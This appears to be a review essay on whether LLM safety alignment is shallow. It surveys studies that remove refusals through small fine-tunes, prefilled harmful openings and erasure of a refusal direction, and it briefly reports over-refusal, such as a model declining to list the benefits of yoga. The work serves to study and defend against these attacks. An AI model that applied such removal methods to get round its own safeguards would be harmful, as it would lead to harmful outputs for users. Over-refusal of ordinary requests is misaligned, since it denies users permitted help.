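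Training on harmless data does not always make a model less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train four open models on five harmless datasets, and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Safety usually fell during the first two passes and then recovered. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as at the start. A third, which at first gave harmful answers 27% of the time, had become safer, and only the smallest was less safe on average.

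They also found that the measured change in safety could depend on the benchmark. After training on school mathematics, one model scored as safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to a harmful request with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Some reported losses of safety may therefore come from incoherent replies rather than harmful ones.

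Accidental loss of safety behavior is still better evidence that alignment is shallow than deliberate removal is, because a tendency that governs much of a model's behavior should be harder to lose by accident. But the evidence is limited, since the loss depends heavily on how the training is done. The harshest training also erased knowledge, so it can remove more than superficial products of alignment.

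### From one language to many

Yang and colleagues trained only in English, but the models also lost their safety behavior in other languages. Llama 2's rate of harmful answers rose from 19.0% to 92.5% in French and from 19.5% to 98.5% in Chinese.

In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of two multilingual models, Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each copy for one pass on 100 examples in one of nine languages, then tested it in all nine. They counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed that it was.

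Whichever language was used for tuning, the loss of safety behavior spread to other languages. After Qwen-2 was tuned in English, its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 50.8% in English, from 0% to 48.6% in Chinese, from 6.1% to 50.2% in Italian, from 3.4% to 42.5% in Arabic and from 9.0% to 40.0% in Bengali. The models could still answer knowledge questions in several languages, so they had not simply stopped working.

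Poppi and colleagues suspected that the languages shared the weights that mattered for safety. To find these weights, they gave each one an importance score for each language:

importance = |change in the weight × sensitivity of the loss to that weight|

The loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to a set of harmful answers in that language. A weight scores highly if tuning changed it a lot and changing it strongly affects their probability. The researchers averaged the scores over many examples and kept the top 20% of weights for each language.

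Two random selections of that size would have 20% of their weights in common. In the Qwen-2 copy tuned in English, the English selection shared 61.5% to 90.5% of its weights with the selections for four other languages, but only 36.2% with a selection based on harmless requests. When the researchers transferred only the weights common to all five languages into the original model, harmful answers rose to 31.7% in English and 23.8% in Arabic. The shared weights therefore account for much of the spread, but not all of it.

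The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.1 when the tuning was in French or Hindi. The overlap across five languages was 59.5% for French and 57.0% for Hindi, against 52.7% and 50.8% for the harmless comparison. The true difference may be larger, since five selections will usually have less in common than two.

Poppi and colleagues identified the weights they call safety-related from the changes made during removal, so their experiment doesn't establish that removal reverses the changes made by the original safety training. To test this, they would have to compare the changes made during removal with those that turned the pretrained model into an assistant.

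Another of their results suggests that the paths need not match. When they froze the shared weights, tuning still removed the models' safety behavior by changing a second set of weights that did not overlap with the first. Transferring this second set into the original Qwen-2 raised harmful answers in English to 30.5%, almost the same as before.

Removing refusals also seems to spread across languages more easily than installing them. Poppi and colleagues cite earlier work in which refusal training in English carried over poorly to other languages, even to Mandarin Chinese, for which models have plenty of training text. But removing refusals in one language carried over to all the languages they tested. If removal simply reversed the original training, the two should spread about equally far.

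One possible reason is that a model must recognize harm in Chinese before it can refuse a harmful request in that language. To comply, it needs only its general habit of following instructions, which already works across languages. The strength of that habit might then explain easy removal as much as any shallowness in the refusals does.

### Examples to install and examples to remove

The table compares the number of safety examples used to train a model's safety behavior with the number of examples that removed it. A dash means the source gives no exact figure.

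| Model | Source | Safety examples used to install | Examples used to remove | Harmful answers before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | Zhou and colleagues | 13 | – | – |
| Safety-tuned LLaMA | Bianchi and colleagues | 500 to 1,000 | – | – |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Yang and colleagues | about 100,000 | 100 | 0% to 99.5% |
| Baichuan 2-13B-Chat | Yang and colleagues | about 200,000 | 100 | 19.0% to 99.5% |
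| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Guo and colleagues | 256, added to Meta's own training | 100, all harmless | 0% to 85.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qi and colleagues | – | 10 | 1.8% to 88.8% |
| GPT-4 | Zhan and colleagues | – | 340 | 6.8% to 94.9% |

In the table, installing safety behavior sometimes used a thousand times as many examples as removing it, but the developers of Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 may have used far more than they needed. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with fewer examples than it took to remove them. Training on 100 harmless examples had removed the models' refusals, and retraining on ten safety examples was enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0%.

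The two kinds of study also started from different models. LIMA and the safety-tuned models from Bianchi and colleagues started out unaligned, and learned to answer requests and refuse harmful ones in the same training. The removal studies started with finished assistants that could already answer requests and only had to stop refusing the harmful ones.

The number of examples also doesn't measure how much the model trained on each one. Qi and colleagues showed their ten examples to the model five times, for 50 presentations in all. Yang and colleagues showed 100 examples to their smaller models 25 times, for 2,500 presentations. Poppi and colleagues showed theirs once. Learning rates also differed, so a single presentation did not have the same effect in each study.

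Examples also differ in how much information they carry. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use a measure in which an example carries more bits the less probable it is under the model. An assistant that nearly always refuses assigns a very low probability to the opening of a compliant answer, so an example with a compliant answer carries many more bits than another refusal.

Removing safety behavior also means teaching a simpler rule, "comply with everything" rather than "refuse harmful requests and help with the rest". A fairer comparison might be teaching a model to refuse everything, which could also take very few examples. Bianchi and colleagues' overcautious model had moved partly in that direction, since it refused harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. The ten examples that restored refusals in Guo and colleagues' models left general benchmark scores broadly stable, but such benchmarks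 do not measure overcaution.

Finally, the percentages come from different measures. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the highest harmfulness score, while Zhan and colleagues also counted partly harmful answers. The form of the test also affects the score. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026), the same tuned model scored 41 out of 100 for misaligned behavior on text alone and 71 on questions with images.

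### What is lost

Refusal is one of many behaviors that alignment training is meant to produce. The 2023 studies also measured capability, which fell only slightly. Llama-2-13B-Chat's average score on six benchmarks fell from 55.8 to 55.1 in Yang and colleagues' experiment, and GPT-4's MMLU score fell from 82.0% to 81.3% in Zhan and colleagues'.

Honesty received less attention. Zhan and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions, but they scored only how informative the answers were. They did not expect the tuned models to be truthful. Yang and colleagues found that scores on the same test fell as they added examples, though not by much with 100 examples.

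Halloran measured false statements directly and found that, after fine-tuning, the rate of false answers on TruthfulQA rose by an average of 8.9 percentage points across the six models. The share of summaries that contradicted or went beyond their source rose by 41.2 points. The models also became worse at following instructions. Llama-3.1-8B's score on one instruction-following test fell from 79.9% to 30.9%. Many of the bad summaries may therefore reflect a general loss of ability rather than a weaker tendency to tell the truth.

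Halloran also removed refusals with a targeted edit to the weights instead of training. The edit was more effective than fine-tuning in three of the six models and less effective in the other three. But it raised false answers by only 3.6 points and slightly reduced bad summaries. General helpfulness fell by 2.2%, compared with 13.4% after fine-tuning.

Refusals can therefore disappear while factual accuracy stays about the same. This makes the loss of refusals weaker evidence that alignment as a whole is shallow, because the other trained traits may be deeper or simply separate. But accuracy is not quite the same as honesty, since a model can answer factual questions correctly and still be willing to deceive a user when that would serve some goal.

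The removal studies provide even less evidence about wider values. Yang and colleagues found that toxic language became 30 times as common in Llama-2-13B-Chat. Otherwise, the 2023 studies mainly tested whether a model would comply with a harmful request, not whether it would lie, sabotage or seek power without being asked. Work on emergent misalignment suggests that such behavior can change too.

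Removing refusals does not turn an assistant back into the pretrained model. A pretrained model may respond to a question with more questions, but Yang and colleagues' tuned models followed ordinary instructions about as well as before. They could also hold a conversation, although this tuning used only single exchanges. They seem closer to the model that Bianchi and colleagues tuned without safety examples, which was helpful but usually complied with malicious instructions.

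This complicates step 4 of the argument, in which a few examples bring back the old behavior. Only the lack of refusals comes back, and the model keeps the helpfulness that post-training brought out. Supporters of the shallow-elicitation account can say that post-training selected both helpfulness and refusal, and that removal reversed only the selection of refusal. Supporters of the dispositional-change account can point out that much of the alignment training survived. But the examples used for deliberate removal reward answering the user, so they don't test whether the helpfulness is also easy to undo.

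The tuned model may also keep traces of its safety training. Guo and colleagues found that after Llama-3.1 was fine-tuned on harmless data, an internal signal favoring refusal still rose when the model processed a harmful request, but a signal favoring compliance now outweighed it.

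## Studies of model internals: what alignment training changes

Refusal rates measure a model's behavior, but they don't show which part of the model alignment training changed. Researchers can look for that part directly in open models, whose weights and activations anyone can inspect. If the shallow-elicitation account is right, they should find few internal differences between an aligned model and its base model, the pretrained model it was built from.

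A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a list of thousands of numbers, called the model's activations at that token, and a final step turns the list into probabilities for the next token. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Some directions in this space correspond to properties of the text, such as its language or mood, and shifting the point along one of them can make the model respond as if the text had more of that property.

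### The first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues compared base models with their aligned versions on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. At each position k in the answer, both models received the request and the answer so far. The researchers then measured how far apart the two predictions for the next token were:

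D_k = Σ_v P_aligned(v) log [P_aligned(v) / P_base(v)]

The sum runs over every possible next token v. D_k is zero when the two models' predictions are identical, and it grows when the aligned model assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, a family of open models from Google, D_k was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. After a compliant opening, the aligned model continued the answer much as the base model would have.

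Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such openings prevent most harmful answers even in a model without alignment training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but that fell to 16.4% when the researchers made it begin with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". In ordinary text, people who have just declined to do something seldom go on to do it, and the base model learned this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making the model likely to open with a refusal.

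Qi and colleagues also explain why training goes no further. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token)

Training can reduce this product to zero by lowering only the first factor, even if the second stays at one. The usual training data has little effect on the second factor. People do not write examples in which an assistant starts to give harmful instructions and then refuses. In RLHF, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the compliant openings that would earn it a low score.

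The protection often fails when something other than the model determines how the answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of one were already in place, and 57.0% of the time when the first forty were. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the aligned model's predictions most for the early tokens. Its predictions had differed most from the examples there, so the gradient, which determines how much training adjusts each weight, was largest there.

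To test whether these early changes cause the loss of refusals, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, strong for the first five tokens and weak afterward. After training on 100 harmful examples, the model answered harmfully 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This is strong evidence that changes to the opening tokens help cause the loss of refusals, at least in this kind of fine-tuning.

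To extend the safety training further into the response, they then wrote 256 examples in which the assistant starts a harmful answer and refuses after up to 100 tokens. They mixed these with ordinary requests to preserve the model's other behavior. Training on this mix increased the model's difference from the base model at later token positions. When the first forty tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the new model gave a harmful answer 4.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the original. It also resisted two other kinds of attack better, and its general abilities hardly changed.

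But harmful fine-tuning still undid this deeper alignment, and the model held up only slightly better when the fine-tuning data were harmless. "Deep" here describes how far into a response the training reaches, not how far a tendency governs the model's conduct. Extending the refusals made them persist under hostile prompts but did not make them much harder to train away. A supporter of the shallow account could add that the model had merely learned a second stock pattern, which is to break off a response partway through.

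### Why training concentrates at the start

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, attribute the concentration of safety training's effects in early tokens to the way language models learn rather than to missing examples. Training adds up a model's prediction errors over all positions. Each prediction depends on the text before it, so they argue that weights affecting early tokens receive corrections from many more errors than weights affecting late tokens. They also argue that the gradient weakens as the context behind a prediction gets longer. The gradient from safety training would then be too weak to change the later positions.

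The researchers treated "base-favored tokens", which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does, as a sign of this unfinished learning. At the start of a response, they counted about 45 in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones. After fifteen tokens, the counts were 35 and 25. Most were punctuation and formatting. When the researchers penalized base-favored tokens while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, the success rate of attacks that force a harmful opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%.

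The drop is large, but its cause is unclear. The penalty pushed the model's predictions far from the base model's at every position, including line breaks and brackets, which are unlikely to be what makes an answer harmful. The counts also compare a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 assistant, so some of the difference may come from the version.

A more general problem with the argument about gradients is that it applies to all next-token training, including pretraining, which does teach models to write long, coherent texts. Qi and colleagues changed the model's behavior at later token positions with only 256 suitable examples, so a shortage of such examples is probably the larger part of the explanation.

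### Whether safety has a place of its own

If safety training changes little, the change might also occupy only a small part of the network. Li and Kim (2026) observe in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* that a model able to fulfill a malicious request must already have the knowledge and reasoning to do so. Safety training then only has to teach the model when to fulfill a request and when to refuse, plus a few standard ways of refusing. Choosing between fulfilling and refusing should need few resources.

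One study found that 1.3% of the units in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.4% of those in Llama-3-8B-Instruct matter for safety but not for general ability. Removing these units raised Llama 2's average rate of harmful answers from 10.0% to 66.0%, but lowered its average score on general benchmarks only from 58.3% to 56.9%. In Llama 3, harmful answers rose from 15.5% to 86.5%, and the benchmark average fell by 3.6 points.

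Another of Li and Kim's results fits less well with a change near the surface. They compared a model's activations for a harmful request alone with its activations for the same request followed by a refusal or a compliant opening. In models with safety training, the activations for the request alone were clearly closer to those with the refusal in every layer, including the earliest. In models without safety training, they tended to be closer to those with the compliant opening. Li and Kim conclude that safety training influences processing from the beginning. They call their evidence necessary but not sufficient for the hypothesis, since safety training may also make subtler changes.

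Other researchers doubt that safety has a separate location at all. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's:

Δ = W_aligned − W_base

They then found the main directions of this change, which account for most of Δ. In five models, harmful and useful fine-tuning interacted with these directions similarly, which suggests that the directions do not carry safety in particular. The parts of an update that lay along them were unusually powerful whether the update came from mathematics problems or from harmful answers. When the researchers trained on a mixture of the two and removed those parts, the model became less harmful but also worse at mathematics.

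They also compared the directions of change that different kinds of training produce. Their measure ignores whether a change goes forward or backward along a direction, so harmful training that simply reversed safety training should have scored as very similar to it. But harmful and safety training were never the most similar pair, and were sometimes the least similar. This is evidence against the idea that harmful training removes alignment by running safety training in reverse, and any mathematical account of reversal has to be consistent with it.

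*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) tests whether different datasets lead researchers to the same safety region, and concludes that consistent regions are unlikely to exist. This doesn't refute Li and Kim's result, because removing the units they identified did disable refusals with little other damage. A few units can be necessary for a behavior without containing it, as a fuse is necessary for a lamp to work. The number of such units is therefore poor evidence of how much safety training changed the model.

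### One direction for refusal

The evidence that alignment training makes a small change is stronger in the activations than in the weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found that a single direction in each one controls whether the model refuses. The models complied with most harmful requests when the researchers erased this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, citing possible danger.

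Erasing the direction left scores on knowledge and mathematics tests almost unchanged. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues suggest this may be because some of its questions are close to topics that models refuse, such as conspiracy theories. In preliminary experiments, they saw no change in the models' personality or in their behavior apart from refusal.

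Removing refusal apparently did not disturb the model's general good character, as we might expect it to if refusal grew out of that character. So refusal looks like a fairly separate mechanism, and we can infer little about the rest of alignment from its loss.

Later studies found a more complex mechanism. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing a single direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals based on safety policy and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, although all 11 shared a common core.

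The refusal direction carries over between languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that removing a direction taken from German, Chinese or Thai raised compliance to around 90% or more in all the languages tested. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) extends this to languages with little training text. The English direction worked in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and the Belarusian one worked in English. Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik had no measurable effect, even in those two languages, where the model's safety behavior was already weak. A shared direction would help explain why fine-tuning in one language removes refusals in others.

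Arditi and colleagues also found the direction in base models, which suggests that safety training uses an existing feature. Some recent base models even refuse harmful requests before any instruction or safety tuning. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), three such models refused 29.5%, 47.5% and 97.5% of 200 harmful requests. Their pretraining may have included filtered text or safety examples. If so, comparing one of these base models with its aligned version will understate the effect of the developer's safety training, because part of that training happened during pretraining.

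Lee and colleagues (2024) found a similar result for toxic language in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They studied a model after direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. As Arditi and colleagues summarize the result, the model became less toxic, but rescaling a small number of weights undid the change. The model had retained what it learned about toxic language in pretraining, but the training had taught it to bypass this. Arditi and colleagues cite this study and two others, including Jain and colleagues' 2023 work on synthetic tasks, as early evidence that fine-tuning leaves the relevant internal circuits largely intact.

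### What a new last step can and cannot do

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They kept all the layers of a base model as they were and changed only the final step, which multiplies the activations h by a matrix W to give every possible next token a score:

scores = (W + ΔW) h

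They trained the adjustment ΔW to match the aligned model's predictions. The adjusted model can change the style of its output by making some tokens more likely than others, but it still relies on the activations that the base model produces. They therefore define any improvement from the adjustment as superficial.

The table gives their results for the smaller of two Llama 2 models.

| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Harmful answers | Toxicity score | Mathematics accuracy | Truthful and informative answers |
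|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 0.77 | 3.7% | 34% |
| Base model with new final step | 0% | 0.00 | 14.0% | 66% |
| Aligned model | 0% | 0.00 | 23.0% | 68% |

Restyling accounted for all of the improvement in safety and toxicity. Averaged over both model sizes, it accounted for 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness. One problem in the mathematics test was to find the total cost of some pastries. The base model added up the prices of only one dozen of each kind. With the new final step, it set out the calculation correctly, as the aligned model did, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

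The new final step also reproduced the aligned model's predictions almost exactly over roughly the first ten tokens, where the aligned and base models differed most, but a gap remained at later positions. This agrees with Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, but it also shows that alignment training as a whole changes later tokens too.

A "superficial" change here can still be large, since the final matrix of a model this size has more than a hundred million weights. The new final step could refuse the right requests only because the base model's activations already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so the result doesn't show that refusing takes no understanding. The requests in this test were blatantly harmful, and a subtler test might have left a gap.

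The gap in mathematics only weakly supports the dispositional-change account. Post-training taught the Llama 2 model to calculate better, or to make better use of what it knew, and neither is a change in its values. The gap in truthfulness is more relevant, but its size differed greatly between the two models. Restyling recovered nearly all of the improvement in the smaller model and two thirds of it in the larger one.

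In the same experiments, tuning the 7-billion-parameter base model on LIMA's small set of examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 66% to 84%, while URIAL, which only adds a prompt, reduced it to 7%. The base model could evidently refuse harmful requests, but the thirteen safety examples in LIMA's set did not reliably make it do so.

### A change in how models produce harm

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that alignment training reorganizes a model. It studies the weights that a model uses to write a harmful answer once it has started to comply, rather than those it uses to refuse. After removal of between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, models wrote far fewer usable harmful answers even when they could not refuse, and often produced incoherent text instead. Most other abilities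 survived, although the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests.

The weights that mattered for one kind of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech. In base models, disabling harmful answers reduced general ability more. The researchers followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through successive stages of its training. Early on, the separation between harmful answers and general ability depended mostly on refusal and disappeared when the model could not refuse. From direct preference optimization onward, the separation remained even when the model could not refuse.

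Alignment training therefore seems to concentrate the production of harmful answers in fewer, more separate weights. This change goes beyond the opening words of a response, which the crudest version of the shallow account does not predict. Orgad and colleagues cannot fully distinguish the effect of alignment from that of additional training in general. However, an instruction-tuned Mistral model without explicit safety training showed no such separation once it could not refuse, which is some evidence that alignment is responsible.

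But reorganizing how a model produces harmful content does not by itself make the model disposed to avoid harm. The aligned models could still write harmful answers when something bypassed their refusal. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also largely restored this ability in models that had lost the critical weights. The researchers describe safety training as calibrating a gate while leaving the underlying capabilities unmodified.

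### A broken route to refusal

Guo and colleagues offer a different explanation of how a model loses its refusals when fine-tuned on harmless data. They propose that pretraining gives the model internal representations of harmful content, and that alignment training connects these to refusal, so that the model responds to a harmful request with "I cannot" instead of an answer. In their account, fine-tuning then disturbs this connection without destroying the representations.

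One study measured how sensitive refusal is to small changes in the weights. Its measure, sharpness, is the largest eigenvalue of the average of g gᵀ over many harmful requests, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal with respect to the weights in one part of the network. Sharpness is high when a small change in the most sensitive direction would greatly alter the chance of refusal. Alignment training reduced sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it rose 11.2-fold in one component of the last layer, while the same measure for answering science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

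Part of this pattern follows from how sharpness is measured. When a model already gives refusals a high probability, the gradient of that probability is small, so any successful safety training would lower the sharpness and any loss of refusals would tend to raise it. The more informative finding is that sharpness rose mainly in the last layers while the middle layers stayed flat.

To test for causation, the researchers copied activations between the aligned model and its fine-tuned version at the point where the response begins, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer's activations had the largest effect on whether the model refused or complied. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those activations already reflect everything the earlier layers computed. A more persuasive result is that a fixed refusal-style opening cut unsafe answers by 50% without changing the weights. The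 opening adds no knowledge about safety, so the fine-tuned model must have kept much of what it needs to refuse.

Guo and colleagues' account of where alignment breaks in the network is compatible with Qi and colleagues' account, which places the change from alignment in the first tokens of the response. Both explain why refusal is easy to lose, and Guo and colleagues' account also explains why ten safety examples were enough to restore it.

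### Harm and refusal as separate signals

The routing account requires that a model represent harm separately from its decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this in versions of Llama and Qwen already tuned as assistants. They examined the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt. A few markers between these two points show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The researchers had noticed that models refuse harmful requests much less often when these markers are missing, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms there.

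Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so to separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers collected the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests they had accepted and harmless ones they had refused. At the end of the request, activations for the accepted harmful requests were close to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they were close to those for accepted harmless requests. Refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. At the first point, activations thus seemed to reflect whether the request was harmful, and at the second, whether the model would refuse it.

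*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges that the model may simply have misjudged those requests by the time it reached the second point. The researchers therefore intervened on the model, using a harmfulness direction computed at the first point, which runs from the average harmless request to the average harmful one, and a refusal direction computed at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity of the two directions was about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Yet adding either direction to a harmless request made the model refuse, so refusals alone could not reveal a difference in what the directions do.

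They therefore gave the model a request and asked instead whether the request could cause harm, to which it should answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request for help making a cake, the model ordinarily answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, reversing the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

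The test shows clearly that the two directions do different things. It shows less clearly that adding the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment unchanged, because "No" is itself a word of refusal. In their slides on the study, Zhao and colleagues report that the refusal direction also produced "No" for the bomb request, where the correct answer was "Certainly". The direction may just make words of refusal more likely, hiding the answer the model would otherwise have given.

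Zhao and colleagues found the same split in some jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. These prompts weakened the refusal signal but often left the harmfulness signal strong. A detector that uses only the harmfulness signal caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks in one Qwen2 model, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect unsafe content, caught 17.8%. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply with it.

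Zhao and colleagues found that when they trained models to accept harmful requests, the models stopped refusing, but the harmfulness signal "remained largely unchanged". This is their most important finding for the argument about depth.

Other groups have found the separation in more models. *HARC* (2026) reports it in five model families, though its extent varies by layer and, in Llama-3.1-8B, is greatest in the late layers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.16 between the two signals in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model. Orgad and colleagues reached a related result by a different method. After their models had lost the ability to write harmful answers, they could still recognize a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it, although the researchers sometimes had to supply the start of the answer to prevent a refusal.

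### How each account reads the surviving judgment

The shallow-elicitation account predicts this result. On this account, a model learns during pretraining which requests are harmful, because people write so often about crime, poison and cruelty. Safety training only connects that knowledge to a refusal. Harmful fine-tuning breaks the connection, but the knowledge survives because it came from pretraining. The success of Chen and colleagues' new final step supports this account, as does the presence of a refusal direction in base models.

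A supporter of the dispositional-change account can reply that the result undermines the inference that alignment is shallow because it is easy to remove. Someone who saw only the refusal rates would wrongly conclude that a few examples had erased the model's representation of harm. If one upstream part of the model survives the loss of refusals, others may too, including tendencies that alignment training did create or strengthen.

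The reply gives good reason to be cautious about what refusal rates measure, but it does not establish that a disposition to avoid harm survived. A swindler can know which acts hurt people and still commit them. A model's judgment that something is harmful counts as a disposition to avoid harm only if it guides what the model does. In the fine-tuned models, that judgment no longer guided refusal, the one behavior the researchers measured. It may still guide other behaviors, such as whether the model adds a warning to a dangerous answer or passes up a chance to do harm that no user requested.

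Zhao and colleagues studied tuned assistants rather than base models, so their experiments do not show whether alignment training strengthened the harmfulness signal. Researchers could test this by measuring the signal in a base model, in the aligned assistant made from it, and in that assistant after harmful fine-tuning. A signal equally strong in all three would favor the shallow account. The dispositional-change account would gain evidence it now lacks if alignment training had strengthened the signal and the stronger signal still affected the harmfully fine-tuned model's behavior in tasks unrelated to refusal.

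## Mathematical accounts of reversal

Step 4 of the argument is that a few contrary examples can bring the old behavior back. The studies of model internals suggest what survives such a reversal, but they don't explain why so little training is enough. There are two proposed mathematical explanations. One attributes easy reversal to the large size of the pretraining data, and the other to how the model's probability is distributed over possible answers when the new training begins.

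### Training as compression

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares an aligned model to a stretched spring. It calls the model's tendency to return to its pretraining behavior "elasticity". The paper won a best paper award at ACL 2025, a major conference on language processing.

Elasticity has two parts. Resistance is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behavior when someone tries to align it. Rebound is the tendency of an aligned model to return quickly toward that behavior when trained in the opposite direction, and faster the more alignment training it has had. Formally, a model is elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than the alignment did, can bring it back to within a small distance of where it started. The definition does not specify how to measure that distance.

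The theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. As in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure of task complexity, probable tokens take few bits to store, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. Ji and colleagues imagine one model compressing three datasets together: the pretraining text D₁, the much smaller alignment set D₂, and a still smaller set D₃ used for later fine-tuning. The model has limited capacity and can learn the probabilities of continuations only up to a certain length. It also has to use one set of probabilities for all three datasets, and the best choice is their average, weighted by size:

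p_pool = (|D₁| p₁ + |D₂| p₂ + |D₃| p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of a continuation in each dataset, and |D₁| is the size of D₁. The largest dataset dominates the average, so a model with limited capacity fits the pretraining data first.

The main theorem describes what happens as D₃ grows. Let k be |D₁| / |D₂|, which is very large, and let l be |D₃| / |D₂|, which is small. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how many bits the model needs for pretraining and alignment text, so that lower values mean a better fit. The theorem states:

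dγ₁/dl < 0, dγ₂/dl > 0, and dγ₂/dl = Θ(−k · dγ₁/dl)

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the new data grow, the fit to pretraining improves and the fit to alignment worsens by about k times as much. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment text, the alignment fit changes roughly 1,000 times as much as the pretraining fit.

The spring analogy comes from this ratio. When someone pulls on two springs joined end to end, the same force acts on both, and the less stiff one stretches more. In the theory, the size of a dataset corresponds to stiffness, and the change in the model's fit to that dataset corresponds to stretching. The alignment set is the smaller dataset, so the model's fit to it changes more.

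The ratio is easier to accept than the direction of the changes. The theorem assumes the three datasets are unrelated, so adding D₃ lowers pretraining's share of the pool and should make the fit to pretraining slightly worse rather than better.

The pool also does not account for the order of training, which is a more serious problem. Suppose that refusals follow harmful requests 10% of the time in the pretraining text and always in the alignment set, and that the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large. The pooled probability of a refusal is then about 10.1%, so a model that matched the pool would refuse barely more often after alignment than before. Real assistants refuse most harmful requests because developers train on the alignment set last, and recent data affect the model far more than their share of the total would suggest.

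The theory relies on the size of pretraining to explain why alignment is easily undone. It would lose that explanation if a defender replied that little pretraining text looks like a conversation with an assistant, so the alignment set dominates the relevant part of the pool.

### The way forward and the way back

Ji and colleagues tested resistance by asking whether training a model backward is easier than training it forward. They split a dataset into three equal parts, fine-tuned a base model on each part in turn, and saved a copy after each. Each copy then answered a set of new prompts. Forward training used a later copy's answers to train an earlier copy, and backward training did the reverse.

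They did this with three Llama base models and three datasets, covering general instructions, truthfulness and safety. Each combination allowed three pairs of copies, and the training loss was lower going back than going forward in all 27 comparisons. Some of the gaps were tiny. In one safety comparison, the loss was 0.2320 going back and 0.2327 going forward. The largest gap was with Llama 3 on general instructions, where the loss was 0.2268 going back and 0.3229 going forward.

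So consistent a result is unlikely to be chance, but lower loss doesn't show that anything pulled the model back. The average loss on a set of answers has two parts:

loss = H(answers) + KL(answers ‖ model)

The first part, H, measures how unpredictable the answers are, and even a perfect model of their source cannot have a loss below it. The second part, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the source, and only this part reflects how much the model has left to learn. Ji and colleagues note that H is fixed for any given dataset. But the two paths use different datasets, because different copies wrote the answers. If the earlier copy's answers were more predictable, the loss would be lower on the way back even without any pull.

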